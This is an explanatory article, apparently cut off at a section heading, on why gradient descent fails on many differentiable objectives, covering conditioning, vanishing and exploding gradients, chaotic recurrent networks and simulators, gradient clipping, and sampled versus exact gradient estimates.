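# Differentiable but hard to optimise: when gradient descent fails and when it works

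## What does differentiability give an optimiser, and what does it leave out?

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, and engineers also use it to tune simulators, controllers and other programs with adjustable numbers, or parameters. It needs an objective, a single number that measures how badly the system is doing. If the objective is differentiable, one can calculate how it responds to a tiny change in each parameter. Gradient descent nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the objective, then repeats the calculation at the new values and nudges again. Differentiability makes this procedure possible, but gradient descent still fails on many differentiable functions, and it is often hard to tell beforehand which ones.

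### Slopes, and how a computer gets them

The derivative of a function f at a point w is the value that (f(w + δ) − f(w))/δ approaches as δ shrinks to zero. On a graph, it is the slope of the tangent line. A function is differentiable at w if that limit exists. Jumps and kinks rule this out. For example, |w| has slope −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right, so it has no slope at zero. A function of many parameters has one slope per parameter at each point, and the gradient is the list of those slopes. People usually picture the parameters as a position on a map and the objective as the height of the ground there, and call this the loss landscape. The gradient points in the steepest uphill direction, so gradient descent moves the opposite way, from w to w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η, the step size, is a small positive number that the user chooses.

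A program is a long string of simple operations, and the chain rule combines their slopes into the slope of the whole. It multiplies the slopes along each route from input to output, then adds the products. In an example from *Differentiable AI*, a set of lecture slides (Toussaint, 2020), f = 3x + 2u and u = 2x. The direct route from x to f has slope 3 and the route through u has slope 2 × 2 = 4, so the total slope is 7. For a step with many inputs and outputs, the slopes form a table called the Jacobian, with a row for each output and a column for each input. The Jacobian of a chain of steps is the product of their Jacobians.

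Backpropagation computes the gradient from the last step to the first. The computer runs the program forwards and stores every intermediate value. Then it works back from the objective, whose slope with respect to itself is 1. At each operation it multiplies the slope so far by the operation's own local slope, and it adds the contributions wherever a value fed into several later operations. When it reaches the inputs, it has the whole gradient. Automatic differentiation is the general name for software that differentiates programs operation by operation, and backpropagation is its "reverse mode".

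Backpropagation computes a program's entire gradient with surprisingly little computation. Changing each parameter slightly and rerunning the program would take n + 1 runs for n parameters, and the result would only be approximate, because a very small change is lost in rounding error and a larger one misses the tangent. Backpropagation handles each link between operations once, so the entire gradient takes at most a constant times as much computation as the program itself. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) traces this theorem to work by Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky in the 1980s. The constant depends on the list of elementary operations, not on the number of parameters or the program's layout. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) gives the classical bound as a factor of 5 for a certain class of functions. The paper on *DiffSharp*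 (2015), a software library, reports that the factor is usually 3 or less and was about 2 on a physics benchmark. Backpropagation does need extra memory, because the backward sweep uses values stored on the way forward.

So to compute a gradient for a system with a million parameters, differentiability replaces a million and one runs with the equivalent of a handful. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) reports a similar advantage over a whole optimisation. For one well-behaved class of functions, the best method using gradients beats the best method using only objective values by a factor of roughly the number of parameters.

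Automatic differentiation guarantees the correct slope only for the program as written, which may differ from the function its author had in mind. *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls* (Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that reads a sine function off a lookup table. The values may be accurate to the last digit, but the slope is zero almost everywhere because the output stays constant between jumps from one table entry to the next.

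The other catch, which matters more here, is that a slope can be exactly right and still useless. Hückelheim and colleagues work through an example in which cos(ωt) is averaged over a time window of length T, and the slope is the derivative of that average with respect to the frequency ω. As the window grows, the average goes to zero whatever ω is, but the exact slope keeps swinging between about −1 and 1 instead of also going to zero. Plotted against ω, the average is a ripple whose height and width both shrink like 1/T, so it never gets any less steep.

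### What a single step guarantees

A slope describes the ground at one point, and a step has to cover some distance. How far one can trust the slope depends on how fast it changes, that is, on the curvature. Let L be an upper bound on the curvature in every direction, everywhere. Then for any step size η,

f(x − ηg) ≤ f(x) − η(1 − Lη/2)|g|²

where |g|² is the squared length of the gradient. The proof, which Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, gives in a couple of lines, starts from the worst case in which the ground curves upwards as sharply as L allows. A step along −g then gains η|g|² from the slope and loses at most Lη²|g|²/2 to the curvature. The gain grows in proportion to the step and the loss with its square, so small steps win. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals |g|²/(2L), and it disappears at η = 2/L.

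This is the descent inequality, and most of the classical theory of gradient descent relies on it. A larger L requires smaller steps. The inequality guarantees that the next step will lower the function value a little, but it doesn't establish how many steps descent will take or what kind of point it will reach.

Unequal curvature can make gradient descent slow, as in the long valley ½(x² + 1000y²), whose lowest point is at (0, 0). The curvature is 1 along x and 1000 along y, so L = 1000 and the step size η must stay below 2/1000 = 0.002. Each step multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 − 1000η. With η = 0.0021, just over the limit, y flips sign and grows by a tenth at every step, and after 100 steps it is nearly 14,000 times its starting value. With η = 0.001, y reaches zero in one step, but x shrinks by only a thousandth per step and is still at 37% of its starting value after 1,000 steps. Tuning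 the step size doesn't help much. The best fixed value, 2/1001 by a formula in Chewi's notes, still leaves about 13.5% of the starting distance after 1,000 steps.

The steep direction limits the step size, so progress along the shallow direction is slow. This problem is called bad conditioning, and it is usually measured by the condition number, the largest curvature divided by the smallest, which is 1000 here. The number of steps that plain gradient descent needs grows in proportion to the condition number. With momentum, which lets the moving point build up speed, it grows roughly with the square root of the condition number, about 32 here. Rescaling works even better if one knows the right scale. Measuring y in units √1000 times smaller turns the valley into a round bowl, which gradient descent can solve in one step. Even without these remedies, gradient descent eventually reaches the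 bottom of the valley.

Neural networks can make progress even when the step size is too large for the descent inequality to guarantee it. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that the largest curvature climbs during training until it sits just above 2/η, where the guarantee no longer holds. In an example from *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022), a small network learning to classify photographs with η = 0.02 reached the threshold curvature of 100 after around 2,200 steps and then hovered there. The objective kept falling overall, with some temporary rises. Damian and colleagues explain this by a feedback loop. The parameters start to bounce across the steepest direction in growing swings, as y does in the valley with a step size of 0.0021. Once the swings are large enough, they push the parameters towards flatter ground,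 where the bouncing dies down. This can't happen on a pure quadratic, which has the same curvature everywhere. The inequality is therefore sufficient for progress but not necessary, and people who train networks mostly find their step sizes by trial and error.

### Where the descent ends

The valley has a usable slope all the way down, but the function s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−50x)), a steep sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, does not. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1, with nearly 99% of the rise between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1. Its slope is 50s(1 − s), which is 12.5 at x = 0 and about 10^(−20) at x = −1.

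Suppose gradient descent starts at x = −1 and has to minimise 1 − s, which means bringing s up to 1. The curvature reaches about 241 near the rise, so the inequality allows step sizes up to about 0.008. With the recommended η = 1/L, it guarantees an improvement of only about 2 × 10^(−43) on the first step. Even at η = 1, more than a hundred times the safe limit, reaching the rise would take on the order of 10^18 steps. In standard double precision, gradient descent would never get there, because numbers near 1 are about 10^(−16) apart and adding a step of 10^(−20) to −1 gives back −1. It stays at −1 even though the function is smooth, its derivative is correct and the descent inequality holds.

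If the objective has a lower bound, gradient descent must eventually reach a point with a small gradient, because each step lowers the objective by at least a fixed multiple of |g|². Chewi shows that among the points visited in N steps, the smallest gradient has length at most √(2(f₀ − f*)/(Nη)), where f₀ is the objective's starting value and f* is its lowest possible value. Blondel and Roulet write that this is the best result theory can offer without further assumptions on the function. The sigmoid run meets this standard before its first step, because its gradient is already tiny, even though its objective is about as bad as it can be.

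The gradient can be zero at points other than the global minimum. One kind is a local minimum that is lower than everything nearby but higher than some point further away. The function x⁴ − 2x² + x/2 has two dips, at x ≈ −1.06 (height −1.51) and x ≈ 0.93 (height −0.52). With small steps, any start to the right of the hump at x ≈ 0.13 ends in the shallower dip, and the slopes measured there give no hint of the deeper one. Another kind is a saddle point, such as the origin of x² − y², where the function rises along the x-axis and falls along the y-axis. Descent that starts exactly on the x-axis converges to the saddle. Descent that starts slightly off the axis eventually escapes, but it moves slowly while the gradient is small.

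Ruling these out requires a strong assumption such as convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, which gives it the shape of a bowl or trough. If a differentiable function is convex, a zero gradient at a point proves that the point is a global minimum. Differentiable functions in general offer no such guarantee. Neural-network objectives are usually not convex, and neither are most objectives from simulators and planning problems.

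### The hope of differentiable programming

Neural networks have succeeded anyway, on a scale that made people want to extend the approach. Blondel and Roulet define differentiable programming as a style of programming in which software can differentiate complex programs from end to end, including loops, branches and data structures, so that gradient descent can set their parameters. David Dalrymple used the term as the title of an essay in 2016, and the AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Yann LeCun helped to spread it and the related term "software 2.0" over the next two years. Blondel and Roulet's long-term aim is for programmers to be able to train any program they can write. They add that running automatic differentiation over existing code won't achieve this, and that people have to design programs with differentiation in mind.

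*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes the practical hope that, because gradients worked so well for neural networks, one need only make the system of interest differentiable, put it in the right place in the pipeline and train everything end to end. Researchers have built differentiable versions of rigid-body physics, computer graphics, molecular dynamics, weather models and nuclear-fusion simulators. With a differentiable physics engine, one can simulate a walking robot, measure how far it got, and carry the gradient of that distance back through every moment of the simulation to the controller's parameters. Others have treated optimisers in the same way, with the update rule's parameters in place of the controller's and an objective that measures how well a network performs after that rule has trained it.

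Metz and colleagues argue that the gradients of a differentiable system may be mathematically correct and still be no use to an algorithm. Toussaint similarly worries that gradients let an optimiser move downhill but do nothing about local optima, which are common in planning, scheduling and physical reasoning. He also suggests why gradients do so well in practice. Gradient descent may be hopeless for solving such a problem from scratch, while fitting a large network to many solved examples of it may be "convex enough". If that is right (he labels the discussion highly subjective), the success of neural networks is evidence that gradient descent can fit networks to data, but much weaker evidence that it can optimise through a simulator or solve a logic puzzle directly.

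We call a system trainable if gradient descent from an ordinary starting point reaches a good solution in a feasible number of steps. The steep sigmoid is differentiable but not trainable from x = −1. The valley is trainable, but gradient descent makes slow progress there.

Gradient descent can fail on a differentiable system in four main ways. Gradients can explode or vanish, because backpropagation multiplies together one Jacobian for each step of the computation. The landscape can be rugged, with so many local minima or sharp ripples that the slope at a point is a poor guide to the overall trend. The objective can contain near-jumps, like the steep sigmoid, where almost all the change happens in a tiny region and the slope is close to zero everywhere else. Finally, the gradient can be uninformative, meaning it is almost the same whatever the right answer is.

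## What happens to a gradient that passes through many steps?

A physics simulator applies the same update at every moment of simulated time. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and applies the same weights to each item. Both have the form

s(t+1) = f(s(t), θ)

where θ is the list of parameters and s is the state, a list of numbers that the system carries from one step to the next. To tune θ by gradient descent, one runs the system for T steps, measures a loss l on the final state, and carries the gradient back through all T steps. The number T is the horizon.

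### A product of Jacobians

The parameters act at every step, so they reach the loss by T different routes. Take the route through step k alone. Let B(k) be the slopes of s(k) with respect to θ at that step. Every later step multiplies the change in the state by its own Jacobian, J(t), the table of slopes of s(t) with respect to s(t−1). Finally, the slopes g of the loss with respect to the last state turn the result into a change in the loss. Adding up the routes gives

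dl/dθ = Σ g J(T) J(T−1) ⋯ J(k+1) B(k), summed over k = 1, …, T.

The term for the last step has no Jacobians, and the term for the first step has T − 1. If the loss also depends on earlier states, each adds a sum of the same form over fewer steps. Metz and colleagues derive this formula and point out that much of machine learning fits it. In an ordinary deep network, for example, the steps are the layers.

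The simplest case is s(t+1) = w·s(t), where the state and the parameter w are both single numbers. Starting from s(0) = 1, the state after T steps is w^T, and its gradient with respect to w is T·w^(T−1). After 100 steps, the gradient is about 1.25 million for w = 1.1 and about 0.003 for w = 0.9, so a difference of 0.2 in w changes the gradient by a factor of more than 400 million.

A real system usually receives new input at each step, so the B(k) do not shrink along with the state. If the products of Jacobians shrink, the terms for early steps become negligible but the terms for recent steps do not. The total gradient can therefore be of ordinary size even when there is a "vanishing gradient" in this sense. Gradient descent then improves the system's short-term behaviour but barely accounts for the effects of its early steps.

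### The Lyapunov exponent

If the state is a single number, the product shrinks when the factors are typically smaller than 1 in size and grows when they are typically larger. If the state is a vector, the factors are Jacobian matrices. When the Jacobian is the same at every step, you can tell whether the product will shrink or grow from its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain directions. When the Jacobian changes from step to step, the eigenvalues of the individual matrices may not predict this. For example, [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [2, 0]] have only zero eigenvalues, but a system that alternates between them multiplies some states by 4 every two steps.

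The safe course is to measure the product itself. The largest Lyapunov exponent is

λ = lim (1/T) ln ‖J(T) J(T−1) ⋯ J(1)‖ as T → ∞

where ‖·‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch any vector. Over a long horizon the product grows or shrinks roughly like e^(λT).

The same product also describes how a tiny change in the starting state affects the final state when the system runs forwards. With λ = 0.1 per step, two runs that start a billionth apart are about half a unit apart after 200 steps, as long as the separation stays small enough for slopes to describe it. If λ is negative, the runs converge. A bounded system with a positive exponent is chaotic, and its sensitivity to the starting state is known as the butterfly effect. Backpropagation is therefore working correctly when gradients explode, because the final state is extremely sensitive to what happened earlier.

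The exponent can depend on the parameters, so the same simulator may have moderate gradients at some parameter values and very large ones at others. Metz and colleagues measured this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot controlled by a neural network. With an ordinary random initialisation, many eigenvalues of the step Jacobians had magnitudes above 1, and the largest eigenvalue of their product grew exponentially. When they multiplied the initial weights by 0.01, most eigenvalues were close to 1 and the product hardly grew. They warn that such stable regions are often not the interesting ones, and that optimisation tends to move towards instability.

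### Steep slopes and rugged landscapes

The logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), is a chaotic system with an exact solution. It maps each number between 0 and 1 to a number between 0 and 1. The slope of a step is 4 − 8x, which falls from 4 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1/2 and −4 at x = 1, so some steps pull nearby points together and others push them apart.

To solve it, write x as sin²φ. One step gives 4 sin²φ cos²φ, which equals sin²(2φ), so each step simply doubles the angle. After T steps,

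x(T) = sin²(2^T arcsin √x(0)).

The slope of x(T) with respect to x(0) is 2^T sin(2^(T+1)φ)/sin(2φ), where φ is the starting angle. The factor 2^T doubles with each step, and the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, about 0.69. The graph of x(T) against x(0) has 2^(T−1) humps, each rising from 0 to 1 and falling back, so the number of humps grows from one at T = 1 to 524,288 at T = 20. By T = 60, most humps are narrower than the gap between neighbouring double-precision numbers.

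The map keeps x(T) between 0 and 1, so a curve that is steep almost everywhere has to keep turning round, which produces the humps. At T = 20 the curve crosses this range 1,048,576 times.

Suppose the objective is x(20) + x(0). Its minimum is 0, at x(0) = 0, and apart from the humps it slopes steadily down towards that point. If gradient descent starts at x(0) = 0.7, the curvature there reaches about 2.6 × 10^12, so the descent inequality guarantees a decrease only for step sizes below about 8 × 10^(−13). With such steps, gradient descent settles in the nearest dip, less than three millionths from where it started, and the objective is still about 0.7.

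With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent fails differently. The slope can exceed a million, so a single update can move x(0) thousands of units outside the range where the map makes sense. The usual remedy is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a chosen threshold but keeps its direction. With a threshold of 1, each update moves x(0) by at most 0.01, which prevents these jumps. But the direction is still almost useless. The humps contribute slopes of up to about a million in either direction, while the overall trend contributes a slope of 1, so the sign of the gradient shows which side of a hump the point is on and practically nothing else. A typical update lands more than 3,000 humps away, where the sign is effectively random, since the trend shifts the odds by less than one in a million.

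Clipping fixes gradients that are too large, but it doesn't help with a rugged landscape, where the trend towards zero is visible only in an average over many humps.

### Steep without being rugged

Gradients can also explode when the loss has only one minimum. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (Farenga and Manzoni, 2026) analyses one of the simplest problems of learning a system from its recorded behaviour. The true system grows or decays at a rate a, so its state at time t is proportional to e^(at). The model has the same form and initial state, but an adjustable rate b. The loss is the average squared gap between the two trajectories up to time T, divided by the average squared size of the true one. For every T, this loss has exactly one minimum, at b = a.

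If the true system grows (a > 0), a long horizon makes the loss flat for b below a and steep for b above it. When b is too small, the model's trajectory soon becomes negligible beside the true one, so the relative error stays close to 1 whatever b is. For b between −a and a, the gradient vanishes like T·e^((b−a)T) as T increases. When b is above a, the model's trajectory becomes much larger than the true one and the error explodes, with a gradient that grows like T·e^(2(b−a)T).

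For a = 1 and T = 20, Farenga and Manzoni's formulas give a gradient of about −0.002 at b = 0.5 and about 13 billion at b = 1.5. The curvature at the minimum approaches 2T² for long horizons and is about 760 here, which suggests a step size of about 1/760. With that step size, the first update moves b by about three millionths from 0.5, but from 1.5 it moves b to about −17 million, where the landscape is so flat that gradient descent never returns. They also show that the distance from the minimum within which theory guarantees convergence shrinks at least as fast as 2/(3T), or about 0.03 here.

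They conclude that matching trajectories may be ill-suited to gradient-based optimisation. The numbers support this for plain gradient descent over long horizons, but this example is easier than the logistic map in one respect. The gradient always has the right sign, negative for every b below a and positive for every b above it, so rescaling every gradient to a fixed length and shortening the steps over time would easily find the answer. The model's exponent b can be positive here without chaos because the state can diverge to infinity and nothing forces the curve to turn round.

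If both the true system and the model decay, the gradient of this loss settles at a finite value as the horizon grows. But Farenga and Manzoni show that with a model simulated in discrete steps, a plain average of the squared errors, not divided by the size of the true trajectory, falls towards zero for every model whose simulation decays, even if the model is wrong. Both trajectories soon reach zero, so averaging over more steps reduces the weight of the early errors that could distinguish the models.

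### Memory in recurrent networks

Researchers first met these problems in recurrent networks. In his diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (Technical University of Munich, 1991), Hochreiter analysed how the error signal decays as it travels back through time. If an input matters only many steps later, the signal that should train the network to remember it has almost vanished by the time it reaches that input.

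Choosing better weights may not fix this. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, found that learning efficiently by gradient descent conflicts with holding on to information for a long time. A follow-up paper, *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, traces the difficulty to the product of Jacobians.

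A network with one unit shows why. Let x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. This unit has two stable resting values, about 0.96 and −0.96, so it can store one bit by staying at one or the other. The storage is robust because each step shrinks a small disturbance to about 17% of its size. The Jacobian of each step is this same factor, about 0.17. The product of 20 such factors is about 3 × 10^(−16), so after 20 steps the gradient of the final state with respect to the starting state is practically zero.

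The bit itself is intact. If the unit had started at −0.96 instead of 0.96, it would have ended at −0.96. The final state depends completely on the first one, but the gradient doesn't reflect this because it measures only the effect of tiny changes, which the unit is designed to erase. The gradient is large only for starting values very close to zero, the boundary between the two resting values. At exactly zero, each step doubles a disturbance, so 20 steps multiply it by about a million. Plotted against the starting value, the final state is a steep S-shaped curve like the sigmoid in the previous section. A unit that started near zero would have useful gradients for a while, but noise could easily flip its bit.

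Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out general conditions. Each Jacobian in a standard recurrent network is the product of the recurrent weight matrix and the slopes of the units. If the slopes never exceed γ and the matrix stretches no vector by as much as 1/γ, the influence of distant steps must vanish exponentially. For tanh units γ is 1, and for sigmoid units it is 1/4, so the weights have to exceed a stretch of 1 or 4 before gradients can explode. (Pascanu and colleagues state the condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue. Their proof bounds the stretch, which can be larger.)

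"On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks" plots the error surface for a single sigmoid unit that had to reach a target value after 50 steps. The surface is a mostly gentle valley with one very steep wall. An ordinary gradient step taken at the wall throws the parameters across the valley and can undo much of the earlier training. The paper proposes rescaling the whole gradient whenever its length passes a threshold. This is a variant of a method from Mikolov's doctoral thesis, which clipped each entry separately. The shortened step lands near the foot of the wall, where ordinary descent can continue. The paper states that the method assumes a wide valley with a single steep wall.

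On real data, clipping cut the error in predicting the next character of English text from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character. On Nottingham, a collection of folk tunes, it cut the error in predicting the next notes from 3.80 to 3.48, although the gains were smaller on two other music collections. Both training and test errors generally improved, which Pascanu and colleagues take as evidence that clipping makes optimisation easier and does not merely prevent overfitting.

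Clipping did not help with gradients that were too small. In one artificial task, the network received a long stream of symbols with an A or a B near the beginning and another in the middle, and had to output their order at the end. With sequences longer than 20 steps, gradient descent failed with or without clipping. Pascanu and colleagues then added a penalty for error signals that grew or shrank as they travelled back. With both the penalty and clipping, the network solved the task every time at lengths of up to 200 steps. The penalty also pushes the network away from its resting states and towards the boundaries between them, which makes exploding gradients more likely, so it should be used with clipping.

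Other researchers changed the network instead, adding gates that protect stored values or using weight matrices that preserve the lengths of vectors. Pascanu and colleagues did not consider chaotic networks and noted that some of their observations might not hold for such networks.

### Stable or chaotic

Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2022), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, took up the chaotic case. Their theorems cover standard recurrent networks with nearly any activation function, piecewise-linear networks, and two popular gated designs, the LSTM and the GRU. What happens to the gradient depends on where the network's state ends up in the long run:

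| Long-run behaviour | Influence of a distant state | Gradient of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stable fixed point or repeating cycle | Vanishes exponentially | Stays bounded |
| Quasi-periodic | May grow or shrink, but more slowly than any exponential | May diverge, but not exponentially |
| Chaotic | Explodes exponentially, for almost every start | Diverges |

Quasi-periodic motion never exactly repeats because it combines rhythms whose periods have no common multiple. The proof for the chaotic case uses Oseledets's theorem, a classical result which implies that almost every starting point leading to the same chaotic attractor (the set of states on which the system settles) has the same largest Lyapunov exponent. For general designs, the guarantee for stable networks covers only a network that is already on its cycle, but for piecewise-linear networks Mikhaeil and colleagues prove it for every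 starting point that leads to the cycle.

Under these theorems, a network that reproduces chaotic data has exploding gradients, because it must itself be chaotic. Designs that force the network to be stable keep the gradients under control, but they also prevent it from learning the chaotic behaviour it is supposed to learn. LSTMs can be chaotic too, so their gates do not prevent exploding gradients. *Data-Driven Random-Feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems* (Čukarska, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to neural ODEs, in which a network supplies the state's rate of change and a numerical solver produces the trajectory. The gradient again grows exponentially with the horizon, whichever solver one uses.

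Theorems about infinite horizons can't be used to work out how long a horizon is too long, so Čukarska and colleagues also give bounds based on finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which can be computed for the horizon in use. Mikhaeil and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the predictability time ln 2/λ, which is the average time a small error takes to double. They tested it with a training method that runs the network freely for a fixed number of steps and then resets its state to match the data. The reset cuts the chain of Jacobians and returns the network to the true trajectory.

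They trained a plain recurrent network, a piecewise-linear one and an LSTM on two textbook chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and a forced Duffing oscillator, and on temperature records from a weather station in Jena. Because chaotic systems can't be predicted exactly far ahead, they judged the networks by whether the long-run shape and rhythm of their output resembled the data's. For all three networks, the best interval between resets was close to the predictability time, which is about 46 steps for their Lorenz data. An LSTM trained on those data reproduced the attractor well with resets every 30 steps, but badly with resets every 5 or every 200.

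At Lorenz's average rate, errors grow only about twentyfold in 200 steps. A computer can easily handle a factor of 20, and clipping should control it, so the size of the gradient is unlikely to be the whole explanation. By then the network and the data may also be on quite different parts of the attractor, which makes the gap between them a poor measure of whether the network has learned the right rule. Two of the comparisons also suggest that gradient size is not the only problem. Ordinary backpropagation with every gradient rescaled to length 1 did much worse, even with an LSTM. Cutting the sequence into pieces of the best length without resetting the state to the data also did much worse, although it shortens the product of Jacobians just as much.

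Metz and colleagues had a similar experience with Ant. They fixed all the randomness in the simulation and plotted the loss along a random line through the controller's parameters. The curve was smooth for a few simulation steps and became more jagged as they added steps. They also tried to train the controller with clipped gradients, but searched over step sizes and clipping thresholds without finding a combination that worked.

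## Why can random sampling beat the exact gradient?

On a rugged landscape like Ant's, the overall trend appears only in an average over many bumps. An optimiser can compute such an average on purpose. Smoothing replaces an objective f by its average over small random perturbations of the parameters:

F(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)]

Here E stands for the average over all random draws, and ε is a list of random numbers, one per parameter, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. σ sets the size of the perturbations. Smoothing removes ripples much narrower than σ and keeps trends much wider than σ. It also removes jumps. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) points out that F has a gradient even if f is discontinuous, because a small change in θ only slightly changes how often each value of f turns up.

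F rarely has a formula, so people estimate its gradient from random draws. On rugged objectives, a method that uses no slopes of f can give a much better estimate than backpropagation, the obvious tool.

### Two estimates of one gradient

The exact gradient estimate runs backpropagation at N randomly perturbed points and averages the results:

(1/N) Σ ∇f(θ + σε(i)), summed over i = 1, …, N.

It is exact in the sense that each term is the true gradient of f at the point drawn. The sampled gradient estimate uses only the values of f:

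(1/(Nσ)) Σ [f(θ + σε(i)) − b] ε(i).

The estimator weights each perturbation by how much it raised or lowered the objective. The baseline b is a fixed number, often f(θ). Subtracting it doesn't change the estimate on average, because the perturbations average to zero, but a good choice of b greatly reduces the variance.

The second formula gives a gradient because F can be written as an integral over all points x, in which f(x) is multiplied by the height at x of a bell curve centred on θ. Changing θ moves the bell curve but does not change f(x), so only the bell curve needs differentiating. Its slope with respect to θ is its height times (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Averaging f times ε/σ therefore gives the gradient of F.

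If f has no jumps, both estimates are right on average, so the one with less variance is better. For the exact estimate, the variance of a single draw is the average squared length of ∇f minus the squared length of ∇F. Suppose a long product of Jacobians produces slopes of about a million in random directions, while F has a slope of about 1. The large slopes must cancel almost perfectly, and it takes about 10^12 draws to reduce the error to 1.

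The sampled estimate doesn't contain those slopes. If f always stays within B of the baseline, the variance of one draw is at most B²d/σ², where d is the number of parameters. This bound depends on the range of f but not on how steep f is. It grows with the number of parameters. It also grows as the perturbations shrink, because the estimate divides the resulting change in f by a smaller σ.

On a smooth function with many parameters, the exact estimate is far more accurate. For a linear function with gradient a, one draw of the exact estimate gives a with no error, whereas one draw of the sampled estimate, with f(θ) as the baseline, has variance (d + 1)|a|², where d is the number of parameters. With a million parameters, it takes about a million draws to bring the typical error down to the length of the gradient. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), an analysis of a recent sampling method, gives the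 same factor, mn + 1, for an m by n table of weights.

### A ripple on a bowl

Metz and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a function of one variable,

l(x) = 0.1 sin(xw/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1,

which they smooth with σ = 0.3. It is a shallow bowl with a ripple on it, and w sets the ripple's frequency. At w = 100, each ripple is about 0.2 wide and its slope reaches about 3.2 in either direction, while the overall slope at x = 5 is 0.1. Smoothing shrinks the ripple's height by a factor of about 10^20, so the smoothed function is practically the bowl alone.

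At x = 5, each draw of the exact estimate returns roughly 0.1, the slope being estimated, plus a random ripple slope between −3.2 and 3.2. The variance is about 5.1, so it takes about 50,000 draws to reduce the standard error to 0.01, a tenth of the slope. The sampled estimate, with the average of l as its baseline, has a variance of about 0.076 and takes about 760 draws to reach the same standard error. At w = 1000 the ripple is ten times steeper but the same height, so the exact estimate takes about 5 million draws, while the sampled one still takes about 760.

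Metz and colleagues plotted each estimate's highest variance between x = −10 and x = 10. The exact estimate had the lower variance when the ripple was slow. As w rose, the exact estimate's variance kept growing while the sampled estimate's stayed constant, so the sampled estimate became the better one.

### Ant and the disks

A long simulation can produce ripples like these by itself. Metz and colleagues ran Ant in the Brax simulator, with a neural network that chose the robot's actions partly at random. They averaged the objective over many random runs of eight steps. The action noise made this average much smoother than the individual runs, so F was well behaved.

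They then measured the variance of the exact estimate at several settings of the controller's parameters. It grew exponentially with the number of simulation steps, at a rate that depended heavily on the setting. Adding runs reduces the error slowly, because halving it takes four times as many. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses sampled estimates, easily outperformed all their attempts to train Ant with gradients from the simulator.

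Their molecular-dynamics experiment had no controller. They placed disks of two sizes at random in a two-dimensional box and used an optimiser to move them into a low-energy arrangement. The large disks had diameter 1, and the small ones had diameter D. To measure how the final energy changes with D, they computed its derivative by backpropagating through up to 256 of the optimiser's steps.

Averaged over random starts, the energy was a well-behaved function of D, but the curves for individual starts varied widely, especially for small D, and the variance of the slope grew quickly with the number of steps. Earlier work tuned D successfully by the same method, but it started the disks close to a stable packing, where a small change in their starting positions doesn't affect the final arrangement. From a random start, such a change can lead to a completely different packing.

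### Training runs as objectives

One can also treat a whole training run as an objective, with settings such as the step size as its parameters. Metz and colleagues replaced the update rule itself with a small neural network, called a learned optimiser. They used it to train a two-layer network with 32 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The objective was the average logarithm of the loss over the run, and they computed its gradient by backpropagating through every update.

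Metz and colleagues used one fixed batch of images, so there was no randomness. The objective was smooth for short training runs, but for longer ones it mixed smooth and very jagged regions. Perturbing the learned optimiser's weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 and averaging made the curve smooth again. The variance of the exact gradient estimate grew only modestly at some weights and exploded at others. Many random directions through the weights were flat and well behaved. The researchers chose the starting point and direction for their plot from ten candidates to highlight the instability, so the plot shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

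*The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) suggests a possible reason for the jaggedness. In a quadratic valley, a single critical step size separates convergence from divergence. Sohl-Dickstein looked for the corresponding boundary in a 272-weight network with one hidden layer of 16 units and a separate step size for each of its two layers. He trained the network for 500 steps, sometimes 1,000, at every pair of step sizes on a grid, always with the same starting weights and data. He coloured each point by whether the run converged or diverged, then zoomed in on the boundary about 50 times, each time doubling the magnification and computing a new image of 4096 by 4096 runs.

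The boundary kept showing new detail over more than ten powers of ten in scale, until the images reached the limits of double-precision numbers. The same happened in all six versions of the experiment, including one with a single training example and one with a linear two-layer network. It even happened with random batches of data, which surprised Sohl-Dickstein because he had expected the noise to spoil the fine structure. A smooth curve has fractal dimension 1, and a curve that fills the plane has dimension 2. According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), a follow-up on transformers, his boundaries had dimensions between 1.17 and 1.98.

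Near such a boundary, a tiny change in step size can turn a successful run into a failed one and back again, so the slope there doesn't reliably show how to improve the step size. Sohl-Dickstein found fractal structure only at the boundary, and he notes that some stretches of it can't be fractal. For example, if the first layer's step size is almost zero, only the output layer trains, which amounts to linear regression. But the boundary still matters for tuning, because the best settings are usually close to it, and a procedure that searches for fast training will move towards it. The sampled estimate is useful there only if one caps the loss of failed runs. Without a cap, a diverging run can have an enormous loss, which makes the bound based on the objective's range useless.

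### Weighting by variance

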